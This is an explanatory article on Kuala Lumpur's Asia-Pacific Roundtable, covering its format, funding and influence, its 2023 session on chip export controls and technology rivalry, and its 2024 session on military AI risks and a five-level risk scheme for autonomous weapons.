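# The Asia-Pacific Roundtable and its sessions on AI and technology

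## What the Asia-Pacific Roundtable is and how it works

The Asia-Pacific Roundtable is an annual conference on security and foreign policy in Kuala Lumpur. A Malaysian think tank, the Institute of Strategic & International Studies (ISIS Malaysia), has convened it since 1987. The institute convenes it on behalf of ASEAN-ISIS, a network of policy institutes from ten countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Recent editions have lasted three days and drawn 300 to 400 people.

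The Roundtable is a Track II meeting, the diplomatic term for unofficial dialogue on policy among scholars, analysts and officials who do not speak for their governments. Nothing said in it commits a state to anything. Track I is official negotiation between governments. Most of the Roundtable's programme concerns rivalry between China and the United States, the South China Sea, Myanmar, trade and the state of ASEAN itself. Technology has had a small place. From 2023 to 2026, the organisers held one session on technology competition, in 2023, and one on the military use of AI, in 2024.

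### The institute and the network

ISIS Malaysia was founded in April 1983. It describes itself in its 2026 programme book as an autonomous research organisation with a mandate to advance Malaysia's strategic interests. Its staff work on foreign policy, economics, social policy, technology and climate. The institute is active in several other unofficial networks. Its *ISIS Annual Report 2018* (2019) lists it as a founding member of the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, a wider Track II body.

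Five institutes, one each from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand, founded ASEAN-ISIS in 1988, a year after the first Roundtable. Institutes from Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam have since joined. The chair rotates every year, and ISIS Malaysia serves as the secretariat. The network is registered with ASEAN and, according to ISIS Malaysia's 2023 programme book, "enjoys a close relationship with Asean governments".

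### From 1987 to the return in person

The first Roundtable had 30 to 40 participants, according to *39th Asia-Pacific Roundtable Will Have A Dedicated Caucus On Myanmar* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report for the Malaysian news agency Bernama. They met at a round table on ISIS Malaysia's premises, the institute's chairman, Mohd Faiz Abdullah, recalled in 2024.

By the 1990s the meeting had grown enough to attract ministers. *APR 37 Report* (Rosli, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reprints a speech in which Michalis Rokas, then the European Union's ambassador to Malaysia, drew on the proceedings of the 1994 meeting. Anwar Ibrahim, now Malaysia's prime minister, gave the keynote that year and thought the Asia-Pacific was probably the last region in the world to need confidence building. A senior Russian foreign ministry official co-chaired a panel on human rights. The 2015 meeting had 319 participants from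 25 countries and ten sessions over two days (Japan Foundation Asia Center, 2015). One session was a debate on the motion that cyber conflict was "Simply a Question of When, Not If", so digital security was on the agenda well before the current interest in AI.

The pandemic forced the organisers to postpone the Roundtable for the first time in 2020. They held the 34th and 35th editions online in 2021 and 2022 and brought delegates back to Kuala Lumpur for the 36th in August 2023. Because of the missed year, the 2026 edition was the 39th rather than the 40th.

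### An edition, step by step

Each year the organisers choose a theme and build the sessions around it. The theme of the 37th Roundtable (2024) was "Crisis in an Interregnum". Faiz explained in his welcoming remarks that the phrase describes a period in which the order that states built after the Second World War is crumbling, its successor has yet to take shape, and rules and regional bodies are not working as they should.

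The Roundtable starts with a dinner on the first evening, where a Malaysian minister speaks. In 2024 and 2025 the speaker was the foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan. The next morning the chairman of ISIS Malaysia and that year's chair of ASEAN-ISIS open the conference, and the panels begin.

Panels are either plenaries, which are for all delegates and have nothing scheduled against them, or concurrent sessions, which run at the same time so that delegates must choose. Both normally last 90 minutes. The organisers publish a short text for each panel, usually a list of questions. There are usually four or five speakers, and the person who opens the session and puts questions to them is called the instigator. At the 2025 plenary on Myanmar, for example, the instigator was Lina Alexandra of the Centre for Strategic and International Studies in Jakarta, and the speakers were the head of a Myanmar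 research institute, the head of the secretariat of a Malaysian advisory group on the country, the president of a Thai foundation and the Red Cross's head of delegation in Myanmar.

Most panellists come from universities and think tanks, but serving officials also take part. ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn, was the main speaker at a plenary in 2024, and a Malaysian deputy minister sat on a panel in 2025. Until 2025 the lunches and dinners between sessions also had speakers, usually ambassadors. On the last morning the prime minister gives a keynote address and, by tradition, takes questions from the audience. The final plenary and closing remarks follow in the afternoon.

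| Edition | Theme | Attendance | Plenaries | Concurrent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36th (2023) | An Age of Strategic Uncertainty | – | 5 | 2 |
| 37th (2024) | Crisis in an Interregnum | over 300, from 31 countries | 5 | 3 |
| 38th (2025) | Recalibrating Asia's Frontiers | over 395, from 44 countries | 5 | 2 |
| 39th (2026) | Accelerating Agency and Action | about 400, from 30 countries | 5 | 0 |

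The attendance figures come from the organisers and are approximate. For 2025, Rosli, Tan and colleagues (2025) count 44 countries in *38APR Report*, while VietnamPlus reports about 400 delegates and 50 experts from 25 countries in *Malaysia urges ASEAN to take stronger action for Myanmar peace*. The lower country count may refer to the experts alone. Faiz gave the 2026 figure on television the day before the conference began.

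In 2026, the organisers kept five plenaries but dropped the concurrent sessions, which reduced the number of panels from seven or eight to five. They added two "fireside chats", half-hour conversations between one guest and a moderator from ISIS Malaysia, and a 90-minute invitation-only caucus. Faiz told Bernama that a caucus would deal with Myanmar. He said governments had kept to their official lines on the subject at ASEAN's recent summit in Cebu, and he expected the experts in Kuala Lumpur to go far deeper.

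The speeches changed too. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was the guest at the welcoming dinner, as Bernama's *ASEAN Must Shape Regional Future Through Greater Agency, Collective Action* confirms. A ministerial address by Belgium's foreign minister and a closing address by Kao replaced the ambassadors' mealtime addresses. With no concurrent sessions, a specialised subject now gets its own panel only if it is given one of the five plenaries. That matters for AI and technology competition, since the sessions on them in 2023 and 2024 were both concurrent.

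### Getting in, and what becomes public

Attendance is free, but applicants must register before a deadline, and the institute vets them. According to ISIS Malaysia's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), staff consider applicants' professional or academic credentials and their "influence in the policymaking ecosystem". They also consider where applicants live, their age and sex, and how many others are coming from the same organisation. Applicants get an answer within ten business days, and the organiser's decision is final. The criteria favour people who already have some part in making policy.

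The Roundtable's published rules contain nothing like the Chatham House Rule, which many Track II meetings follow and under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. ISIS Malaysia's *Terms & conditions* for 2025 let delegates film and record for personal use, encourage them to post about the event on social media, and require them to accept that others may record them. The code of conduct in ISIS Malaysia's delegate guide, *Accelerating agency and action* (2026), covers harassment and respectful behaviour but not attribution. ISIS Malaysia lets journalists cover the event and, in the guidelines on its *Media* page, asks them to credit the Roundtable in anything they produce from it. It is unclear whether the 2026 caucus had stricter rules.

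The main public record is the report that ISIS Malaysia's staff write after a roundtable. The reports for 2024 and 2025 contain the principal speeches in full and a summary of each panel that attributes views to named speakers. The summaries need some care as evidence because they are the host institute's paraphrases, with a page or less for an hour and a half of discussion. They report what panellists argued but seldom how well the arguments stood up to questions, and those of the 2025 plenaries on Myanmar and the United States attribute nothing to the audience.

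Video is less consistently available. ISIS Malaysia put recordings of the 2023 proceedings online. Before the 2025 edition, it told delegates in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that there would be no recordings, yet the report on that year directs readers to videos of the key remarks. The restriction most likely covered the panels and not the speeches. The institute repeated the no-recordings notice in 2026.

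### Who pays

Delegates pay nothing, so the Roundtable depends on partners. In 2023 Faiz said their "generous contributions and assistance" made the event possible, but not how much each gave. Seven partners supported all four editions from 2023 to 2026: the Australian, Chinese, Japanese and US governments through their missions or ministries, New Zealand's foreign ministry, the European Union's delegation, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation close to the Christian Democrats. South Korea's embassy joined in 2024. India's High Commission was a partner in 2024 and 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2025 only, and the Boao Forum for Asia, a conference organisation based in China, in 2026.

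Several of these partners also supply speakers. From 2023 to 2025, the foreign diplomats who gave mealtime addresses came from the same three missions every year, those of the European Union, China and Australia. In 2026 the guests at the two fireside chats, Australia's High Commissioner and the Boao Forum's secretary-general, also came from partners. The Red Cross, which supported the conference in 2025, had an official on that year's Myanmar panel. Contributing money does not seem to be enough to secure a speech, though, since the US and Japanese embassies contributed in all four years and none of their diplomats gave one of these addresses.

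The funders include governments that are open rivals, which makes it hard for any one of them to control what is said on the panels, and the organisers have invited Chinese and American scholars to debate on the same stage. Envoys, however, can use their addresses to state their governments' positions. In 2025 the Chinese ambassador, Ouyang Yujing, used his to accuse an unnamed country outside the region of trying to build another NATO in Asia. The conference is unofficial, but his government was helping to fund it.

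### The claim to a place in the world's top 20

The organisers have often said that the Roundtable ranks among the world's top 20 conferences of its kind. In 2023 their wording was "top 20 think-tank strategic-security focused conferences". ISIS Malaysia's *37th APR programme book* (2024) and the 2026 programme book both include versions of the claim. On its website for the 2025 edition, ISIS Malaysia described the Roundtable more modestly, as one of the region's premier gatherings. The organisers don't name the ranking behind the claim in any of these descriptions.

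The probable source is the Global Go To Think Tank Index, which James McGann ran at the University of Pennsylvania and which included a ranking of think tank conferences. The *2019 Global Go To Think Tank Index Report* (McGann, 2020) placed the Roundtable 28th of 65, with the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore first and the Munich Security Conference fourth. The Roundtable may have ranked higher in an earlier or later edition. The organisers may also have counted only security conferences, since the list also includes entries such as an African food policy network and the free-market Mont Pelerin Society. Removing the six entries above the Roundtable that clearly concern economics, food or religion would raise it to 22nd, which is close to the claim but still short of it.

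McGann built the index from nominations and votes by academics, journalists, officials and think tank staff, and panels of experts made the final selection. The index measures reputation, so even a confirmed place in the top 20 would be weak evidence of the quality of the discussions. By reputation, the Roundtable is well known but not top-ranked.

### Do such meetings influence policy?

The usual example of Track II influence in Southeast Asia is the ASEAN Regional Forum, an annual security meeting of foreign ministers from ASEAN, China, the United States, Russia and others. In a 1991 memorandum, *A Time for Initiative*, ASEAN-ISIS proposed that ASEAN use its existing yearly conference with outside partners for security talks. ASEAN's leaders agreed in 1992 to discuss security there, and the Forum held its first working meeting in Bangkok in 1994.

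The sequence makes some influence likely, but its extent is unclear. Australia, Canada and Japan were promoting schemes for regional security talks in the same period, and the end of the Cold War had given ASEAN's governments their own reasons to want them. The credit also belongs more to the network and its memorandum than to the Roundtable as a conference. Anwar has since criticised the Forum, telling the 37th Roundtable (2024) that it was among the ASEAN mechanisms that "now appear to plod along by fact of existence".

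Herman Kraft, a political scientist at the University of the Philippines, made the best-known criticism in *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track Two Diplomacy in Southeast Asia* (2000). Kraft argued that officials listen to the region's Track II institutes because the institutes are close to governments, but that this closeness limits how far they can question official policy. He has remained involved in Track II diplomacy, and ISIS Malaysia's *Activity Report 2023* lists him among the participants in a dialogue that the institute hosted that October.

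The institutes have close ties to their governments. Faiz accompanied the prime minister to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2023 and represents Malaysia in the ASEAN Regional Forum's group of experts. Rizal Sukma ran the Indonesian member of ASEAN-ISIS, became Indonesia's ambassador in London and then returned to the institute. Angeline Tan, an ISIS Malaysia analyst, contributed to a foreign policy framework that Malaysia's foreign ministry published in 2021. Such ties can raise doubts about the institutes' independence, but they are also the most plausible way for ideas discussed at the roundtable to reach a ministry.

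Faiz replied for the organisers in his opening remarks in 2025. He said that people in Track II know the official positions but "are not bound by them", and that the Roundtable draws mainly on people outside government so that they can test ideas that officials cannot. In his view, the conference would have failed if the discussions only echoed official scripts.

The published record partly supports him. At the Myanmar plenary that year, Fuadi Pitsuwan, the Thai panellist, said his own country's response to the crisis lacked a cohesive vision and was focused only on the short term. Min Zin, the Myanmar researcher, wanted a stronger version of ASEAN's peace plan and argued that ASEAN's members should consider other ways of dealing with the military. In 2026 the organisers devoted a plenary to which of ASEAN's mechanisms had become "ritualistic exercises". One would expect less criticism from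 a forum that merely repeats what governments say. But this doesn't settle Kraft's point, because governments can tolerate criticism from experts without acting on it.

A direct test of the Roundtable's influence would be to trace a proposal made there into policy. In his closing reflections in 2025, Jusuf Wanandi, a veteran of the Indonesian institute, called for a summit of the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement among 15 Asian and Pacific countries, alongside ASEAN's meetings that October. The leaders met in Kuala Lumpur that month, but Malaysia was chairing ASEAN and had its own reasons to host them, so the timing alone doesn't show that the speech made any difference.

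The record does show that the Roundtable offers access to government leaders. ASEAN (2026) announced that Kao would meet the prime minister and other Malaysian ministers on the sidelines of the 39th Roundtable. In *Closing Address at the 39th Asia-Pacific Roundtable*, Kao (2026) called the conference a respected fixture in the region, though a guest's compliment is weak evidence of influence. If the Roundtable does change minds, it may well do so in sideline meetings or the closed caucus, which outsiders have little chance of observing.

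## The 2023 session on technology competition and cyberspace

Technology featured more at the Roundtable in the years before 2023 than it has since. The theme of the 32nd Roundtable (2018) was "Disruption: People, Technology, Power and Security". ISIS Malaysia's *The 32nd Asia-Pacific Roundtable* (2018) covers an evening panel on foreign policy in the digital age and a concurrent session on AI, autonomous systems and cyberspace in war. At that session, Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security in Washington said the major powers saw AI as critical to their future strength. A Red Cross legal adviser warned that autonomous weapons and cyber-attacks could affect the laws of armed conflict. The 33rd Roundtable (2019) met a month after the US government restricted American sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. ISIS Malaysia's *The 33rd Asia-Pacific Roundtable* (2019)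 describes a plenary on states' online influence operations and a concurrent session on technological rivalry. In a blog post published by Pacific Forum (2019), one young participant described leaving with thoughts of the "precarious situation" of countries that relied on Huawei's networks.

The 34th Roundtable (2021) had a session on digital sovereignty, roughly a state's claim to control the data and networks on its territory. Xu Longdi, of the China Institute of International Studies, described a "trilemma" between protecting privacy, keeping data inside a country and letting it cross borders (Daniel, Meena and colleagues, *APR 34 Report*, 2021). Farlina Said, an ISIS Malaysia analyst, warned that security worries could lead countries to develop their own technology, causing standards to diverge. The 35th Roundtable (2022) had no session on technology or cyber security. The closest session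 listed in ISIS Malaysia's *35 APR Programme Book* (2022) was a panel on China's economic strategy, for which the organisers asked what China's wish for technological self-reliance meant for its competition with the United States.

### The panel and its questions

The organisers returned to the subject at the 36th Roundtable in 2023 with a session called "The competition for technology, power and influence". It was held on the afternoon of 9 August, at the same time as one on Japan's strategic outlook. In the programme, ISIS Malaysia asked who was shaping the rules of cyberspace and its industries, and what options Southeast Asian countries had as competition over semiconductors intensified. It also asked how small and medium-sized states could keep their autonomy and security in a divided sector, and how they could work with companies to do so.

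The instigator was Elina Noor of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who had spent most of her career at ISIS Malaysia. Jasmine Begum ran legal and government affairs for Microsoft in the ASEAN region and had spoken at the 2019 session on technological rivalry. Mark Manantan directed work on cyber security and critical technologies at Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu. Sun Jisheng, vice-president of the China Foreign Affairs University, studies political language and has written a book on how the Bush administration talked about the Iraq War. Caitríona Heinl, of the Azure Forum in Ireland, works on preventing conflict in cyberspace. None of the five came from the chip industry or spoke for the US government, although US policy was the main reason for asking about semiconductors.

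### The US controls on advanced chips

The US Commerce Department published the policy on 7 October 2022. Until then it had mostly acted against individual Chinese companies. It put Huawei on a list of restricted buyers in May 2019, and in 2020 it required foreign factories to get a licence before using American technology to make chips for the company. The 2022 rule covered China as a whole. The department said it acted because China was using advanced chips to modernise its armed forces and commit human rights abuses.

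Exporters now needed a licence to sell China a chip that met both of two thresholds, and officials would normally refuse it. The first threshold was exchanging data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of each operation. Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992. Its data links run at 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule covered it. Nvidia then brought out the A800, which had the same processing power but links of only 400 gigabytes per second, and sold it in China until the department dropped the speed threshold in October 2023.

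The department also restricted the means of making chips. American toolmakers needed a licence to supply Chinese plants that produced logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, or advanced memory chips, and American citizens needed one to help those plants. Japan and the Netherlands, where other leading toolmakers are based, agreed to introduce their own controls. Japan's took effect on 23 July 2023, just over two weeks before the session. On 1 August China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking.

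Malaysia's main role in the industry comes late in production. Fabrication plants build circuits on silicon wafers. Assembly plants then cut the wafers into chips, connect them, seal them in protective packages and test them. Malaysian officials usually say the country does about 13% of this work worldwide. Intel has had an assembly plant in Penang since 1972.

A chip can remain under US jurisdiction through all these steps. A chip above the thresholds that was made with American software or tools needs a US licence to go to China, even if a Malaysian plant finished it and no American company is involved in the sale. Few of the chips packaged in Malaysia in 2022 were that powerful, so the direct effect was probably small. The indirect exposure is larger, because Malaysian plants depend on foreign wafers, machines and customers, and many of their chips go into electronics built in China. The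 plants can lose business in a dispute between two other governments, though they can also gain it when companies move production out of China.

### How the speakers explained the rivalry

The session summary in ISIS Malaysia's report on the 36th Roundtable gives a position for each of the four speakers, but some of the most concrete points are in its two longest paragraphs, where no speaker is named. The summary also describes no direct clash between speakers, so readers have to infer their disagreements from what each one stressed.

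Sun presented the Chinese view. She said China had once learned from the West and was proud of companies such as Huawei, but then faced claims that its 5G equipment was a security risk. In her account, China usually looked at technology passively and had no overt strategic ambitions, but the competition was now creating "containment and bottlenecks" that held back its development.

The complaint about bottlenecks is a fair description of the October 2022 rule, which cut off inputs that China couldn't yet make for itself. Three weeks before the rule appeared, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that keeping a few generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. The claim of passivity is much harder to accept, because China had strategic aims of its own, though these may be legitimate. In 2015 its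 government adopted an industrial plan with targets for domestic production, and in 2017 it set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. China's ambassador to Malaysia explained the country's new economic strategy and its strategic effects at the previous year's Roundtable, according to Tan, Said and colleagues (2022), in *APR 35 Report*. The organisers had introduced that strategy as an effort to strengthen China's technological capabilities.

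Heinl, who did not single out either side, said that channels of communication between the US and Chinese governments were strained or absent, that neither had made its red lines clear, and that regulation of new technologies was underdeveloped. These problems made it harder to reduce the risk of conflict. Her concern about communication was justified, since China had suspended several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

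If Sun is right that the problem is containment, it will end only when the United States lifts its restrictions. Heinl instead blames poor communication, which the two governments could improve to make their competition safer without either giving it up. Heinl's remedy was more attainable in 2023, but it offered little to a country whose trade the restrictions were already affecting.

### Who makes the rules for cyberspace

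By 2023, governments had been arguing about rules for cyberspace at the United Nations for two decades. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. ASEAN's members endorsed the norms in principle in 2018. China and Russia have pressed for new binding rules and stress each state's right to control the internet on its own territory. The United States and its allies argue that existing international law applies online, and they want companies and civil society to join the discussion.

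Begum defended the role of companies, saying that industry had been important in every industrial revolution, once by building highways and now by building digital ones. She accepted that technology firms may view geopolitical tension opportunistically, but thought they could also adopt principles that make the system more stable, for example on how they manage data. She had made a similar argument in 2019, when she spoke about a Microsoft initiative that appears in that year's report as the "Digital Vienna Convention". This is almost certainly an error for the Digital Geneva Convention, which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed in 2017 to protect civilians from cyber-attacks by states.

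Companies run much of this infrastructure, so rules made without them would be hard to apply. But a firm can rewrite its internal principles when its interests change, and Begum's own remark about opportunism is a reason for governments not to rely on those principles.

Manantan said that discussions of influence usually divide countries into rule-makers and rule-takers, but that developing states also need to examine how digital change affects their own society, industry and environment. He suggested that they write laws that draw on relationalism, the view in international relations theory that ties between states shape the states themselves and their interests. The summary gives no example of such a law, so the proposal is hard to assess. His more basic point, that a country should start from its own needs before choosing between foreign models, is easier to apply.

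One example from the discussion was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Many people were sceptical of it at first, particularly in countries with modest economic ties to Europe, but it gained influence as technology and policy matured. Southeast Asian governments adapted parts of it, as Thailand did in its 2019 data protection act and Indonesia in its 2022 law. Scholars call the spread of European rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect".

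A participant compared this with the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of digital infrastructure projects abroad, which can spread Chinese technical standards along with the equipment. The summary calls the programme "opt-in" because countries are free to stay out. A government has that choice when it signs the contract, but leaving ten years later is harder because it would mean replacing a working network, which costs far more than amending a borrowed privacy law.

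AI appears only once in the summary, in a suggestion that other countries might exclude China from agreements on regulating the technology because they disagreed with its use of biometrics, such as facial recognition. China was soon included in at least one important agreement, the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which it signed with the United States, the European Union and others at a summit in Britain in November 2023. However, the declaration is non-binding, and the other signatories did not face the harder question of whether to include China in a treaty with rules on surveillance.

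### What options Southeast Asia had

The summary's discussion of semiconductors focuses more on companies than on governments. According to the summary, South Korean chipmakers would have to judge whether American incentives were enough to justify moving entire supply chains out of China. Samsung and SK Hynix both had large memory plants there, and the Commerce Department had given them a one-year exemption from the equipment controls. The US subsidy law of August 2022 barred companies that accepted its money from expanding advanced production in China for ten years.

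Many firms were still investing in China despite a rise in non-tariff barriers. Others might choose a "China + 1" strategy and open mirror sites in Southeast Asia or elsewhere. The summary's example is Taiwanese investment in the European Union, probably a reference to the Dresden plant that the chipmaker TSMC had announced the day before. Malaysia could benefit from the rivalry, since a company looking for a second site might choose Penang. But other countries were competing for the same projects, and some had far more money for subsidies.

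Telecoms was a clearer example of governments making their own choice. Despite calls to avoid Chinese suppliers, ASEAN's members had not "ripped and replaced" the equipment in their networks. Together with the selective borrowing from European privacy law, this suggests a partial answer to the question about autonomy: a state can take technology and rules from several sources and decide case by case.

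The approach works where a government can decide what to buy or which clauses to enact, so Malaysia could adapt the GDPR to its own needs. Export controls give the buyer much less choice, because they depend on the supplier controlling technology that the buyer can't replace. Malaysia could not, for example, write a local version of the US licensing rule. The summary does not discuss this limit.

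### Anwar on the "Chip War"

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim discussed the subject in his keynote the next morning, which ISIS Malaysia printed in full. He said that division between China and the United States was now mainly affecting trade and technology. The race for advanced semiconductors "could have taken a productive turn" but had become another major source of hostility, "the so-called Chip War". He said sanctions, export cuts and retaliation would affect supply chains and economic cooperation more widely. They also influenced how the two powers dealt with other countries, which put pressure on developing countries seeking the best options from every provider.

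He added that both powers kept giving assurances that they were not forcing anyone to choose between them. In his view, that was still "the only choice offered, if not by word, then by deed".

He gave no example, and the previous day's session only partly supports his description. If the choice had been binary for all technology, ASEAN's members could hardly have kept their Chinese telecoms equipment while drawing on European law and American investment. His description fits advanced chips better, since a company that ships restricted products to China without a licence risks US penalties and the loss of American technology. Even for those chips, the US rule did not require Malaysia to stop trading with China, and it mostly did not cover the older kinds of chip that make up most of Malaysia's output.

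Anwar credited "healthy rivalry" with helping to bring better trade agreements and easier access to technology, and said Southeast Asia should use the opportunities its outside partners provided. But he objected to "unfettered" rivalry in which each power counted the other's loss as its own gain, and he wanted Malaysia to keep using its good relations with both. At the trade plenary that followed, Yeo Lay Hwee of the Singapore Institute of International Affairs likewise said that a binary framework did not match ASEAN's approach, because its members were reluctant to take sides. Anwar later made this reluctance part of his pitch to investors, telling a semiconductor conference in Kuala Lumpur in May 2024 that he was offering Malaysia as the most neutral and non-aligned place to make chips.

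## The 2024 session on artificial intelligence in war

ISIS Malaysia gave AI its own session at the 37th Roundtable in 2024. The session, "AIMing for errors: future battlefields and the challenge of AI", took place on the afternoon of 5 June, at the same time as sessions on the Global South and on climate policy.

In the programme, ISIS Malaysia called the military use of AI inevitable, whether for sifting through images or in autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. The institute expected the countries with the most advanced AI to dictate the rules. It asked whether the region was prepared for armed forces to adopt AI, how AI would affect state responsibility in conflict and in peacetime, and whether ASEAN could build safer practices.

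Farlina Said of ISIS Malaysia was the instigator. Michael Raska studies military innovation at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. Lieutenant General R. S. Panwar served in the Indian Army's signals corps for four decades. Since 2021 he has taken part in Track II talks on military AI with experts from the United States, China, Russia and the European Union. Su Wai Mon teaches law at Universiti Malaya and works on AI and maritime security. The panel included no American or Chinese speakers and no one from an AI company or a Southeast Asian defence ministry.

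### The pledge that did not exist

The organisers also wanted middle powers to uphold pledges such as those between the United States and China "banning the use of AI in autonomous weapons and nuclear warheads". The two governments had made no such pledge. The mistake probably comes from a South China Morning Post report that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping were about to announce such a ban. The report appeared a few days before the two presidents met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. At that meeting, they agreed only that their governments would hold talks on the risks of AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, three weeks before the Roundtable's session, and issued no joint statement.

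Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear commitment is political, not legally binding, and it covers only the decision to launch, so AI could still be used in early warning or in planning strikes. Neither meeting produced limits on autonomous weapons. The delegates in Kuala Lumpur therefore had no agreement between the two powers to build on, and the Lima agreement five months later covered only half of what the organisers had described.

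### Machines that replace soldiers

Raska argued that countries compete over AI for national and international power as a whole, not only for better weapons. Smaller states compete too. He said machines in war were moving from helping soldiers to replacing them, although the summary by Rosli and colleagues contains no example. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage helps an analyst, who still decides what to do about them. A drone that finds and attacks a vehicle by itself does both the analyst's and the pilot's work.

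Part of this change predates modern AI. Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radar and dives into it, has been in service for decades. Its publicly known features don't require machine learning, because a radar can be found by the signal it emits. Newer systems can use AI to recognise targets by their appearance, which extends autonomy to many more kinds of target and creates more ways to make a mistake.

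Raska's second theme was the private sector. Armed forces have limited money and must choose what to develop first, while commercial firms now drive much of the innovation. He concluded that states must align their strategies with these firms. But firms can withdraw, as Google did in 2018 when it decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested. The Pentagon found other suppliers. A Southeast Asian defence ministry that had built its systems around one foreign company's software would have fewer alternatives, and could also lose access if the supplier's government restricted exports, as the United States had done with chips.

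He added that countries have different strategic cultures and would divide decisions between people and machines differently. If he is right, ASEAN's members will find it hard to agree on one standard of human control, even before they negotiate with anyone else.

### How military AI can fail

Panwar focused on risks from the technology itself. He had set out the technical argument at greater length in a book chapter, *A Qualitative Risk Evaluation Model for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (Panwar, 2024). Unlike conventional software, whose rules are written by programmers, a machine-learning system derives its rules from data, and even its developers may not know how it turns an input into an output. Errors or gaps in the data can therefore cause unintended behaviour, and an enemy can also plant false data.

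Brittleness is the tendency of such a system to fail badly in situations unlike those it learned from. A program that has learned to recognise tanks from desert photographs might miss a tank in a forest or mistake a tractor for a tank. This is a particular problem in war because opponents try to create unfamiliar situations. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) also lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the main risks of AI-powered weapons, along with unanticipated escalation and the erosion of human oversight.

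Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine's output without examining it critically. An operator who accepts every recommendation adds little protection, which weakens the usual reassurance that a person will approve each attack. The problem predates machine learning. In March 2003 the crew of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft that their system had classified as an incoming missile, and both airmen died.

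### Panwar's risk hierarchy

At the session, Panwar called for putting principles into practice by testing and classifying AI-enabled weapons according to risk. His chapter gives the full scheme, which sorts systems into five levels. He argues that one set of safeguards for all military AI would be too lenient for the most dangerous systems and too strict for harmless ones.

| Level | What belongs there | How to treat it |
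|---|---|---|
| 1. Unacceptable risk | Fully autonomous nuclear weapons; weapons that go on learning in the field; fully autonomous weapons that seek out people | Do not develop |
| 2. High risk | Semi-autonomous nuclear weapons; armed swarms; most other fully autonomous offensive weapons | Stringent checks at every stage, from design to deployment |
| 3. Medium risk | Semi-autonomous weapons; purely defensive autonomous weapons; sensors and launchers in autonomous networks | Rigorous testing against performance standards |
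| 4. Trust requirements | Software that suggests attack options to commanders | Explainable outputs; training against over-reliance |
| 5. Negligible risk | Other software, for example for logistics and maintenance | Codes of conduct |

A weapon is semi-autonomous in this scheme if a human makes the decision to attack. Panwar counts a weapon as fully autonomous even if a human supervises and can stop it, because a fast battle may leave the human no time to step in.

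Five criteria determine a weapon's level:

- **Structure:** whether the weapon senses, decides and attacks from a single platform, across a network or as a swarm.
- **Autonomy:** semi-autonomous, fully autonomous or still learning while in use.
- **Target:** equipment only, lethal in general or specifically people.
- **Role:** purely defensive or not.
- **Destructive power:** nuclear or not.

The first three criteria have three possible values each and the other two have two each, which makes 108 combinations. Panwar reduces them to ten classes of weapon, because some values outweigh all the others. A fully autonomous nuclear weapon, for instance, is unacceptable whatever its structure.

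One of Panwar's examples is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it in 2020 against fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. Panwar takes the report to mean that the drone hunted them autonomously. He classifies it as a single platform, fully autonomous, lethal, offensive and non-nuclear, which puts it at level 2. There were also reports, later denied, that the Kargu-2 could recognise faces and hunt particular people. If they were true, the third criterion would change from "lethal" to "human targeting" and the drone would move to level 1, which is for weapons that no one should build.

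The UN panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their targets without an operator, and the manufacturer has said that a human decides whether to attack. Panwar concedes that autonomy usually depends on software, that users can easily switch modes, and that only the developer or user would know a system's real level of risk. A treaty based on his levels would therefore have to rely heavily on what governments declared about their own weapons.

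The five criteria do not always determine the risk level either. Panwar gives the American XQ-58 Valkyrie drone and a swarm that Israel used against Hamas identical values on all five, yet he rates the Valkyrie high risk and the swarm medium risk. He rates purely defensive weapons lower because armies mostly use them over their own territory, where they are less likely to harm civilians unlawfully. That reasoning leaves out accidents like the one in Kuwait, although reliable performance in battle is one of the two aims of his scheme.

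A larger gap for Southeast Asia is that the hierarchy covers only armed conflict. Panwar discusses "grey zone" operations, hostile acts short of war, but says they need a separate model because the main danger there is accidental escalation. He also assumes that civilians are unlikely to be present. In the South China Sea, where rival coastguards confront each other among fishing boats, accidental escalation and danger to civilians could arise together. The organisers had asked about state responsibility in peacetime, but the published summary contains no answer.

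Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) also includes a proposal to grade weapons by risk, using a different five-tier scheme from Panwar's, by a veteran of 36 years in the US military. The case for such schemes is that governments can discuss specific classes of weapon instead of arguing about all of them together. Panwar suggests that governments start with low-risk systems, where agreement is easiest, and then move on to higher-risk ones.

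He also thought international rules could develop from states regulating themselves. Commanders have their own reasons to avoid unpredictable weapons, which may miss the enemy or kill their own troops. His model is a 2012 US Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, which requires senior officials' approval for many kinds of autonomous weapon. The argument is persuasive for weapons that don't work well, but less so for those that work well enough to give one side an advantage while putting civilians at greater risk. A government can also withdraw its own directive at any time.

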